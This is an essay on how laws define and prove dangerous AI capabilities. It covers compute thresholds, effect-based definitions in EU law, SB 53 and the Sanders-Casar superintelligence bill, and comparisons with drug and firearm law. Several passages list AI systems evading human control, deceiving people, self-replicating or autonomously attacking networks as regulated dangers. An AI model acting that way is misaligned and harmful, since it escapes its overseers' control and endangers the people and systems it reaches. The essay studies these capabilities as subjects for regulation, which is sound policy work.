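# Defining and Proving Dangerous AI Capabilities in Law

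## What a law against a dangerous AI capability has to establish

In AI law and policy, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could lead to serious harm. The usual examples are breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and producing sexual images of real people without their consent. Some laws and bills impose duties, bans or penalties based on what a system can do, so that the state can act before anyone is harmed. Since 2 December 2026, for instance, the European Union has banned the supply of AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including some systems whose makers never intended that use. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid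 gender violence pushback* (2026).

A law against a dangerous AI capability works only if someone can say what it covers and prove that a particular system is covered. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, makes this point in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper about how to write the most advanced AI models into law. If nobody can tell whether a product falls under a rule, officials cannot enforce the rule and companies cannot obey it. Some companies will do too much out of caution, and others will do too little by accident and be penalized. Vague wording can also spread from one law to another. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) observe in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for people who draft AI laws, that drafters reuse definitions from earlier laws and that the wording carries through to enforcement, sometimes with unintended effects.

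Several laws use the amount of computing that goes into training a model as a stand-in for danger. That amount is easy to establish, and the developer can estimate it before training starts. Nobody can measure the model's capabilities until it exists, and even then measuring them is much harder than counting calculations.

### Why the makers may not know

If a payroll program pays overtime at one and a half times the hourly rate, a programmer wrote that rule, and anyone who wants to prove it can find the line of code and read it out in court. Large programs often behave in ways their programmers didn't expect, but that behavior still comes from particular lines in the code.

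Developers of the models behind chatbots and coding assistants write a training procedure, and the models' behaviour emerges from it. A model starts as an enormous set of numbers, called weights. The training program feeds it examples (text, images, computer code), measures its mistakes, and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Over billions or trillions of examples, the model develops skills. Nobody writes a rule for spotting a flaw in a web server, so an investigator who suspects a model has that skill has no line of code to look for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, what these models learn is spread across billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output.

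Developers test their models and usually know a good deal about them, but they can miss capabilities for several reasons. The goal they train for only partly matches what they want. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word in a text when the developer wants a helpful assistant. A model that gets good at predicting computer code may well learn a lot about how code breaks, whether or not anyone wanted that. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Abilities can also grow after training ends. Developers get better results from the same weights by letting the model run for longer on each problem, or by adding a scaffold, meaning software and tools that let it plan, browse and act. A developer who tested a model honestly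 could therefore be wrong about it within months, even if the weights haven't changed.

This means a developer can truthfully tell a court that it never built a model to do something, even if the model does it. Most of the proof therefore has to come from observing the model's behavior, and tests have limits too.

### Capability, propensity, use, risk and harm

Suppose a regulator alleges that an AI model, Model M, can substantially help non-experts attack computer systems. The developer denies this, and nobody has yet traced an attack to the model.

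Model M is fictional, but the allegation against it is plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in controlled tests that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Anthropic's own researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the model's skill at turning software flaws into working attacks as one of the main reasons for restricting its release, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. The wording of the allegation also has a precedent in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order covered large models that could enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" or substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction.

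People who argue about a model like this tend to slide between five different things.

*Capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does it. AISI's finding is a claim about capability, specifically what the model could do when testers had explicitly directed it to attack and given it access to the network. The finding is much less informative if it is reported without those conditions.

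*Propensity* is how likely a system is to do something it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate people. Such a system may do badly at persuasion despite its skills. Similarly, Model M might be able to write a working attack but still refuse nineteen out of twenty requests.

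*Use* is what a person does with the system, such as getting an attack program from Model M and running it against a hospital. *Harm* is what follows, such as the hospital's doctors being unable to open their patients' records for a week. The *International AI Safety Report* defines *risk* as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Risk depends largely on factors outside the model. A copy of Model M on one locked-down laboratory computer has the same capability as a copy that anyone can download, but it poses far less risk.

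These distinctions matter when the developer responds to the charge. "It can't do that" denies the capability. "It refuses when people ask" is about propensity, "our customers are banks testing their own defences" is about use, and "nobody has been hurt" is about harm. If the law prohibits the capability, only the first response directly disputes the allegation. The others may affect the penalty, or whether the regulator should have brought the case. Legislators have taken different views on how much built-in refusals should count.

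### Banning a capability, a use or an outcome

A legislature worried about AI-assisted break-ins could forbid companies to release a model that can help with them, forbid people to use a model for a break-in, or hold someone responsible for the damage afterwards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) calls these capability, use and outcome prohibitions. A capability prohibition targets what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. A use prohibition targets a particular application, regardless of what else the system can do. An outcome prohibition targets a specified harmful result, regardless of the design or intention behind it.

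What officials have to do depends on whether the law prohibits a capability, a use or an outcome. A capability prohibition requires tests before release, so someone has to design the tests, get access to the model and decide what counts as failing. A use prohibition calls for ordinary policing, in which investigators look for a suspect, chat logs and usually some evidence of intent. Breaking into computers is already a crime in most countries, so the use of a model may make little legal difference. An outcome prohibition depends on incident reports and liability rules, and somebody has to notice the damage, report it and connect it to the model. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that this connection can be hard to make because responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the firms that build products on it, the organisations that run those products, and the users.

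Of the three, only the capability prohibition lets the state act before anyone has misused anything. This is its appeal, but it also makes proof difficult. Investigators have no misuse, such as a break-in, to examine, so the case depends on disputed predictions about what the model would do.

Governments have mostly taken the easier course of prohibiting uses of AI rather than capabilities. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the rules, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood at the end of July 2026, and found 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with about a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Ten of the 24 capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates and six from Australia, two countries whose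 AI prohibitions mostly use the word "should".

None of the 127 defines a level of capability at which it takes effect, which is a bigger problem for anyone who has to apply them. The rules on loss of control (AI systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down) illustrate this. Emirati ethics documents rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. An assessment framework in New South Wales covers limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. No two of these share a threshold or a trigger, and a developer could not use them to work out what level of capability is too high.

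The sample excludes defence, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models, so the count cannot show that capability bans are rare everywhere. It does suggest that governments regulating models built elsewhere write prohibitions most readily when they can add them to existing law, such as criminal law or online-safety rules.

Actual provisions can also mix the types. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on intimate images to the EU's AI Act. A supplier breaks the ban if producing such images is the system's intended purpose. A supplier also breaks it if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design, training, capabilities or features make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. Capability can therefore be part of the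 case against a supplier, but it is not enough by itself. Someone who merely uses the system breaks the ban only by using it to produce such images. According to the preamble, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical capability to generate images.

### Elements, burdens and standards of proof

Lawyers call each fact that a rule requires an *element*. In most legal systems, the elements of theft are that a person took something, that it was property, that it belonged to someone else, and that the person had a dishonest intention. If any element is missing, there is no theft, however badly the person behaved. The EU ban works the same way. A supplier who never intended a system to produce such images has not broken the ban if the system's safeguards are adequate, regardless of what the system could produce without those safeguards.

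A statute might forbid anyone to release a model "that can give non-experts substantial help in attacking computer systems". It is easy to settle whether the developer released Model M, but not whether the model fits that description. A non-expert could be a teenager with no training or a professional programmer who has never worked in security. Help could mean a finished attack program or an explanation of material already in textbooks. "Substantial" requires a baseline, and the natural one is what the same person could do with a search engine and other available tools. The field calls the difference "uplift". Few governments ask for tests of it. Among 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying AI, Schwab and colleagues found two that name tests of human uplift, one in the EU's code of practice and one in AISI's published approach to evaluations.

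The *burden of proof* determines which side has to convince the decision-maker. It matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the side with the burden then loses. The accuser normally has the burden, but a legislature can shift part of it with a presumption, a fact the law treats as true until the other side disproves it.

The *standard of proof* is how sure the decision-maker has to be. Criminal courts in the English-speaking world require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the US Constitution requires it for every element of a crime. Civil courts in the English-speaking world usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence in the US and the balance of probabilities in England. American law also has a standard in between, "clear and convincing evidence",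 for civil matters with a lot at stake, such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital. Other legal traditions have different standards. In a German civil court, the judge has to be convinced, which sounds more demanding than finding a claim more likely true than not.

Only "more likely than not" translates neatly into a number, anything above 50%, but rough figures still show how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose a tribunal, after hearing all the evidence, thinks it 70% likely that Model M's help is substantial. The regulator has proved that element on the ordinary civil standard, but would clearly fail on the criminal standard and probably on the middle one. Now suppose the tribunal is also 70% sure, on separate evidence, that non-experts could actually get this help. If the two questions are independent, the chance that both answers are yes is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. But common-law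 courts generally take the elements one at a time, so the regulator proves both and wins the case, even though there is a 51% chance that at least one of them is false. Each element added to the definition of capability can lower the chance that all of them are true.

The kind of proceeding usually determines the standard of proof, among other things. In a criminal prosecution, which may lead to a prison sentence, the state must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. For serious offences, those elements normally include the defendant's state of mind, for example that the developer knew what Model M could do. Such knowledge is hard to prove when a system can surprise its own developers.

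A regulator's finding is a decision by a public authority, often after its own investigation, and it commonly needs no more than the civil standard. It can lead to a fine or an order to change or withdraw the model. The developer can usually challenge the finding in court. In many such cases, American judges ask whether the agency had "substantial evidence", meaning enough that a reasonable person could accept its conclusion, rather than deciding for themselves what Model M can do. They may therefore uphold a finding that they would not have made.

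A civil claimant seeks compensation or a court order to stop something. A hospital that sued Model M's developer for damages would have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that it suffered a loss, that the developer was legally at fault or had supplied a defective product, and that the fault or defect caused the loss. The hospital has no loss to sue over until an attack happens. After an attack, the capability may be easy to prove, since the hospital could use the attacker's chat logs as evidence of what the model did. The dispute would then be about whether the attacker would have got in without the model.

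## Defining the danger by how a system is made or by what it can bring about

A legislature can avoid most of these problems of proof if it defines the regulated models by what went into them. Lawmakers usually choose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), and crossing it creates a presumption that the developer can try to rebut. President Biden's executive order used 10^26, as does SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models.

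Developers can estimate the figure with simple arithmetic. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That exceeds the EU's threshold and is a little over a third of California's.

Outsiders can check the estimate. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 of them, so a developer who wants to finish in about three months needs roughly 30,000 chips. A project of that size generates purchase orders, cloud invoices and electricity bills. An auditor can compare these records with the developer's estimate without understanding what the model has learned.

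*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions that stack proxies tend to stop serving their purpose. The link between compute and capability is also weakening, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the new model would fall below California's threshold. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's skill for a fraction of the compute.

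California's legislators tried to deal with this in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version that the state senate passed that May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, *or* with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped the performance test and required more than 10^26 operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. The performance test would have extended the bill to more models as training became more efficient, whereas the cost test would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper.

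### What happened to the machine gun

The US Supreme Court interpreted a definition of this kind in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024). Federal law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the rifle forward with the other hand. Each recoil pushes the rifle back and resets the trigger, and the forward pressure then bumps the trigger against the finger again. A rifle with a bump stock can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute.

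For years the federal firearms agency told manufacturers that most bump stocks were legal. In 2017 a gunman using bump stocks killed 60 people at a concert in Las Vegas, and the agency then reclassified the devices as machine guns. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun dealer, handed in two bump stocks and sued.

Cargill won by six votes to three. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, examined the trigger mechanism part by part and concluded that the trigger functions once for every shot, however fast the shots come. He added that the firing isn't automatic either, since the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the shooter pulls the trigger once and gets a stream of bullets, which is what Congress was worried about. Justice Alito agreed with her that the Congress that wrote the law would have seen no important difference between a machine gun and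 a rifle with a bump stock, but he voted with the majority because of the law's text.

The majority also remarked that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire. A bump stock would probably have met that effect-based definition. Congress instead described the mechanism that produced rapid fire in the machine guns it knew, and bump stocks later produced it by a different mechanism.

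A developer who trains a model on a larger model's outputs, and so gets much the same capabilities with fewer than 10^26 operations, is in Cargill's position. Some courts read statutes more generously than the court in Cargill did, and the EU's Court of Justice gives a lot of weight to a law's purpose. But it is hard to see how any court could read 10^26 to mean 10^25. A numerical threshold is easy to prove because it leaves little to interpret, which also means a judge can't stretch it to cover something new.

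### Describing the harm instead

Biden's order defined dangerous models both by how they were made and by what they could do. Under its main definition, a model had to be trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of weights. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order listed three such dangers: substantially lowering the barrier to weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

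The words "such as" came before the list, so other dangers could count too. Safeguards did not affect whether a model met the definition, so one that refused every request for help with a weapon still met it if it was capable of helping.

No company ever had to work out what "powerful" or "substantially" meant in practice, because the order used a compute threshold to determine who had to file reports. The government wanted the reports because of the effects models could have, but the interim threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order directed the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions to replace this threshold, but the department had not finalised them when Trump revoked the order.

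SB 53 similarly uses compute to determine which models it covers, and a definition of "catastrophic risk" to determine what the largest developers have to assess and write about. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. Risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form don't count. Federal drafts have used the same casualty and damage figures.

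The figures can be applied exactly after a disaster, but beforehand someone has to predict how many people an incident would hurt and decide whether the chance of it is "material". The statute gives no probability, so a developer who puts the chance at one in a thousand per year could argue either way. The threshold of 50 people is also arbitrary, and a bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set it at 100. The words "single incident" could exclude some very large losses. An AI-run fraud that took $2 million from each of a thousand companies would cost $2 billion in all, but it might count as a thousand incidents.

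A rough definition of the danger is probably good enough for a law that makes companies write down how they handle their worst risks, because they can still write the assessment. Legislators evidently agree. Proof becomes much harder when the penalties include prison.

### Effects in the criminal courts

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines drugs by their effect. Chemists used to get around the list of banned drugs by slightly changing a molecule, and the government had to keep adding names. The Act covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance has such an effect if it alters someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. Alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, ordinary food, medicines and drugs already on the list are exempt. Suppliers can get up to seven years in prison.

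As in a case about an AI capability, the prosecutor has to prove what a substance could do, whether or not it has done it to anyone. The government's expert advisers on drugs warned in July 2015, before the Act passed, that nobody could prove psychoactivity beyond dispute, because the only definitive evidence is human experience, which people seldom document. The Home Office settled on indirect proof. A laboratory identifies the chemical, and an expert then gives an opinion based on published reports of its effects or on test-tube experiments showing whether it acts on the same brain receptors as known drugs, so nobody has to take the drug for the court.

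Many of the disputes have been about nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which plainly affects people's minds. In 2017 two trials collapsed because the gas is also an anaesthetic and medicines are exempt. Later that year, the Court of Appeal settled the point in *R v Chapman*, ruling that canisters sold for a high are not medicines, even though hospitals use the same gas. In *R v Rochester* (2018) the defence argued that the definition's words about the central nervous system cover only substances that act on it directly. The court disagreed, but the defence could make the argument because the drafters had included some mechanism in a definition that was supposed to be about effects. In 2023 the government put nitrous oxide on the list of banned drugs by name, which also made it a crime to possess the gas for its effects.

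Ireland had tried this first, in 2010, and found prosecution harder. Its law requires a "significant" disturbance or change in someone's thinking, mood, behaviour or movement, or a capacity to cause dependence. Five years later the Irish police had won four prosecutions, and a detective told the BBC that scientists had not been able to provide the evidence. Even so, most of the shops that had sold these drugs openly had closed, partly because of separate bans on particular substances and a power to shut sellers down through civil orders. The British definition leaves out the word "significant", which makes it easier to prove that a substance meets it. But without exemptions, the definition would also cover coffee.

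Legislators writing AI laws face the same trade-off. A law that covers any help with a cyberattack makes cases easy to prove, but it also makes nearly every chatbot illegal. Requiring substantial help keeps most chatbots legal, but prosecutors then have the same trouble with proof as the Irish police. Proof is also harder for AI than for drugs. A molecule is the same in every case, so experts can study it once and reuse the results, whereas a new model needs new tests, and a new scaffold can put the old results in doubt.

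### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious effect-based definition so far is in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). Both versions went to committee. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by what a system can do. It would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on advanced AI until the department had safety rules in place. The House bill uses compute for the pause, with a threshold of 10^25 operations that the head of the department would adjust every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

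Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill's sponsors count a system as superintelligence if it either exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities "across most domains" or has "sufficient capabilities to destroy ...", for instance by overthrowing the federal government.

The comparison with humans had already changed by then. In a summary from early September, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A machine exactly as good as people at everything would have met that wording but not the later one, which requires a system to exceed human performance. The later wording also leaves open which people to compare a system with. Current models have more legal knowledge than most doctors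 and more medical knowledge than most lawyers. Whether they exceed "human" performance depends on whether the standard is an average adult or the best specialist in each field, and on how one divides human thought into domains when deciding what counts as "most" of them.

A different problem with the test about destroying or disempowering humanity is that nobody can run it. Evaluators can ask a model to break into a practice network, but they have no comparable exercise for overthrowing a civilisation. They would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, and whether those are "sufficient" depends on the rest of the world, including how well people defend themselves. The same weights could meet the definition one year and fail it the next because governments had improved their security.

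The sponsors seem to have anticipated this, because the bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and reports that the bill lists six. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the capacity to hack into computers by getting round restrictions. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of these traits. Some people who broke the law recklessly could go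 to prison for up to 20 years.

Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading models already in use. It cites the sponsors' own press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The magazine also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in research. People can argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

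A defence lawyer would reply that automating "the process" means automating all of it, from the first idea to the finished model, and that a press release isn't a statute. American courts resolve serious ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But that argument wouldn't help with deception, because a capacity to deceive humans, without some further limit, describes any model that can bluff at poker. It is difficult to imagine a useful language model without that capacity, and nobody has built one.

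The phrase "could lead to" may also be unconstitutionally vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered certain listed crimes and any other crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and then guess how dangerous it was, which the Court held made the provision too vague to enforce. The Court said that juries may still judge whether a defendant's actual conduct was risky. A prosecutor would argue that a jury does this when a trial concerns one particular model, while the defence would argue that "could lead to superintelligence" requires the jury to assess a chain of future inventions.

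Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. According to Reason, the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

### Does a ban on an outcome come too late?

Some campaigners would define the forbidden system more simply, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez objects to this in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Hernandez argues that a law that defines a system by the final catastrophe can't apply until the catastrophe has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it. Ordinary law can tolerate vague definitions because society survives the mistakes. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the mistake is terrible, but courts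 can still try later cases.

Hernandez also expects companies to exploit any vagueness, as multinationals do when they arrange their affairs to stay just short of tax evasion. A ban that companies could avoid 80% of the time would be useless for preventing extinction. Hernandez therefore proposes banning the steps that lead to it, with precise thresholds and strict liability, under which a developer is liable even if it was not at fault. The model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as zero yield for tests, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. For AI, Hernandez suggests, only as illustrations, thresholds for abilities such as replicating autonomously, acquiring resources at scale or deceiving people systematically.

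The objection holds for laws that wait for harm, but not for laws about what a thing *could* do. British prosecutors can win a conviction for supplying a drug that nobody has swallowed, because the Act uses the words "capable of". The Sanders and Casar bill uses the phrase "sufficient capabilities", and SB 53 refers to a foreseeable risk. All three can apply before anyone is hurt, but they lack an easy way to prove a case, which may delay enforcement as much as waiting for harm would.

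The tax example can also support the case against precise definitions. Tax codes are full of exact thresholds, and tax advisers plan around them. Britain added a deliberately broad rule against abusive tax arrangements in 2013 because precise rules had not been enough. The bump stocks in Cargill also fell outside a precise definition. Hernandez is surely right that vague laws are hard to enforce, but people can still avoid a precise law because they can see exactly what it doesn't cover.

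The International Atomic Energy Agency calls eight kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors use this figure to plan their inspections, and a state may legally own far more. The missile figures come from an informal arrangement among exporting countries. The nuclear figures work as well as they do because a bomb needs fissile material, which inspectors can weigh, and the amount needed has not fallen tenfold every few years.

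Compute is the closest thing AI has to plutonium, but Hernandez dismisses compute caps as a blunt proxy that companies will game. That criticism is fair, but replacing the caps with thresholds for replication or deception means giving up a quantity that can be measured directly. Someone would have to decide how many copies, on whose computers and with how much help, count as "autonomous" replication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes halting dangerous advances altogether by limiting training compute, which rival governments could check by tracking AI chips. For governments that don't trust each other, a crude limit they can verify may be more useful than a better one they would argue about.

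Strict liability also has limits. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), which concerned the same definition of a machine gun as *Cargill*, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the owner knew the rifle could fire automatically. The Court was reluctant to assume that Congress meant to imprison people who didn't know what their property could do. A developer whose model learned something unexpected would cite *Staples*. Congress could explicitly write strict liability into an AI law, and fines would raise fewer difficulties than prison, but Hernandez objects that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business.

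### One tool, two users

Suppose a company builds a security tool on Model M. The tool searches a network for flaws and writes a working attack program for each one to prove that the flaw is real. On Monday, a hospital runs the tool on its own network and repairs what it finds. On Tuesday, a gang runs an identical copy on the same network, finds a flaw the staff haven't yet fixed, and demands a ransom.

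A compute threshold doesn't take either day into account. If Model M was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, it is above the EU's threshold and below California's, and so is any other model trained with that many, including one that can't hack at all.

The tool would have fit the description in Biden's order almost perfectly, because the hospital paid for automated discovery and exploitation of flaws across a wide range of targets. A small, specialised version might have fallen outside the order, which covered only models with broad training data and tens of billions of weights. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, the hospital could be in legal trouble on Monday, because the bill covers possession and lists hacking as a trait.

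SB 53 gives the strangest result because its definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang member reads and approves every step of an attack on a hospital, the attack arguably falls outside that part of the definition. An attack on one hospital is also unlikely to reach the threshold of a billion dollars in property damage, and losing access to patient records for a week may not count as property damage.

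More careful wording of the capability won't fix this. The hospital and the gang use the same capability, but only the hospital has the network owner's permission, and that permission isn't in the model's weights. British drug law handled the same problem with nitrous oxide by exempting medicines, health professionals and approved research. An AI law could similarly ban the capability in general and exempt licensed defenders. Somebody would then have to check who the users are, and the law would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

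### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law start by picking out companies rather than defining dangerous models. It could select companies by, for example, how much they spend on AI research and development each year. The duties would then cover how the company works, including how it tests models, protects them from theft and uses them internally before release.

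The argument for regulating AI companies instead of individual models starts with the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Because a model's abilities can grow after training, the compute used in one training run is an increasingly poor measure of the danger. Some risks also come from the company as a whole. Poor security, for example, makes all of a company's models easier to steal. Banking regulators take a similar approach, supervising the bank rather than trying to list every dangerous loan.

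A legal threshold based on research spending would be relatively easy to prove, because accountants already audit that spending and a company would struggle to hide a billion dollars of it from its own investors. SB 53 partly takes this approach, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers of covered models that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

A spending threshold can miss a small company with a dangerous model. Anyone can take a capable model with public weights and train it further on attack programs for less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulators may need some model-based rules as a backstop. A large company could also spread its research over several smaller ones, which is why SB 53 counts affiliates.

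Company-based rules also work better for imposing duties than for imposing bans. A regulator can order a large developer to test every new model for hacking ability without defining how much ability is too much. But if the regulator wants to stop a release because of the test results, it will have to say what limit the model exceeded.

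## Defining the danger by comparison with a known case

A regulator may be able to identify a model that is too good at hacking without being able to say how much hacking ability is too much. A rule can then cover that model and any other at least as capable. American drug law has used such comparisons for forty years, and the EU's AI Act uses one to decide which general-purpose models are subject to the heaviest duties.

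The US Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 was an early attempt to stop chemists from slightly changing a banned molecule and selling the result legally, the same problem that later led Britain to define drugs by their effect. Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), lawyers for two convicted sellers of synthetic cannabis, describe the trade in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case. Sellers used the chemical JWH-018 until the government banned it in March 2011. They then switched to AM-2201, and many moved to XLR-11 when Congress was about to ban AM-2201 in July 2012. The Analogue Act lets prosecutors treat a substitute like XLR-11 as if it were already banned.

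### Candle wax and crack cocaine

Under the Act, a "controlled substance analogue" is a substance

- whose chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a drug on one of the two strictest federal lists;
- which has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug; or
- which a particular person claims or intends to have such an effect.

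The substance must also be intended for human consumption, which is why sellers print "not for human consumption" on the packets.

Courts have disagreed about how to read the "or" in this definition. In 1999 two men in the US Virgin Islands sold an undercover agent $800 worth of candle wax and flour, which they said was crack cocaine. The trial court treated structure, effect and claimed effect as three alternatives, so the claim alone made the mixture an analogue. In *United States v. Hodge* (2003) the federal appeals court disagreed. It held that an analogue must have a similar structure *and* that it must also have a similar effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The court found the grammar ambiguous and relied on Congress's aim of stopping underground chemists. It also drew on the reasoning in an earlier ruling that, without the structure requirement, analogues would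 include caffeine, alcohol and powdered sugar passed off as cocaine.

Most federal courts read the definition this way. The structure requirement therefore keeps coffee legal, much as the list of exemptions does in the British law.

The comparisons of structure and effect need not be with the same drug. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Demott* (2018), prosecutors compared a stimulant's structure with that of methcathinone, and its effect with those of methcathinone and ecstasy. The defendants called this a hybrid theory, but the court found that the statute's wording plainly allowed it.

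### What the accused has to know

Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal ran a convenience store in a small Oklahoma town, where they sold incense containing a synthetic drug. At their trial, prosecutors tried to prove that the two men knew the drug resembled JWH-018 in structure and marijuana in effect. The prosecutors had no evidence that either man knew anything about the drug's structure, so they persuaded the judge to tell the jury that it could infer knowledge of the structure from knowledge of the effect.

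The appeals court threw out the convictions in *United States v. Makkar* (2015). Neil Gorsuch, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that inferring a similar chemical structure from similar effects is a logical fallacy, because things that share one characteristic need not share another. Tylenol and aspirin both relieve pain, but most scientists put them in different chemical groups. The government's own drug agency had also published guidance saying that JWH-018 is not structurally related to the active ingredient of cannabis.

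The trial judge had also kept the jury from hearing that the two men asked state police to test the incense and offered to stop selling it until the results came back. The appeals court held that this evidence mattered, because people who know the answer have little reason to ask for a test. An AI developer who voluntarily sent a model to a government laboratory for testing could make the same argument.

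A few months earlier, the Supreme Court had decided what a seller must know in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Virginia with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. The Court held that prosecutors can prove the necessary knowledge in two ways. They can show that the seller knew the substance was controlled, even if he had no idea what it was. Or they can show that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he thought it was legal. Chief Justice Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He gave the example of two cough suppressants that people also take for fun, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, and challenged readers to say which was controlled. (It's hydrocodone.)

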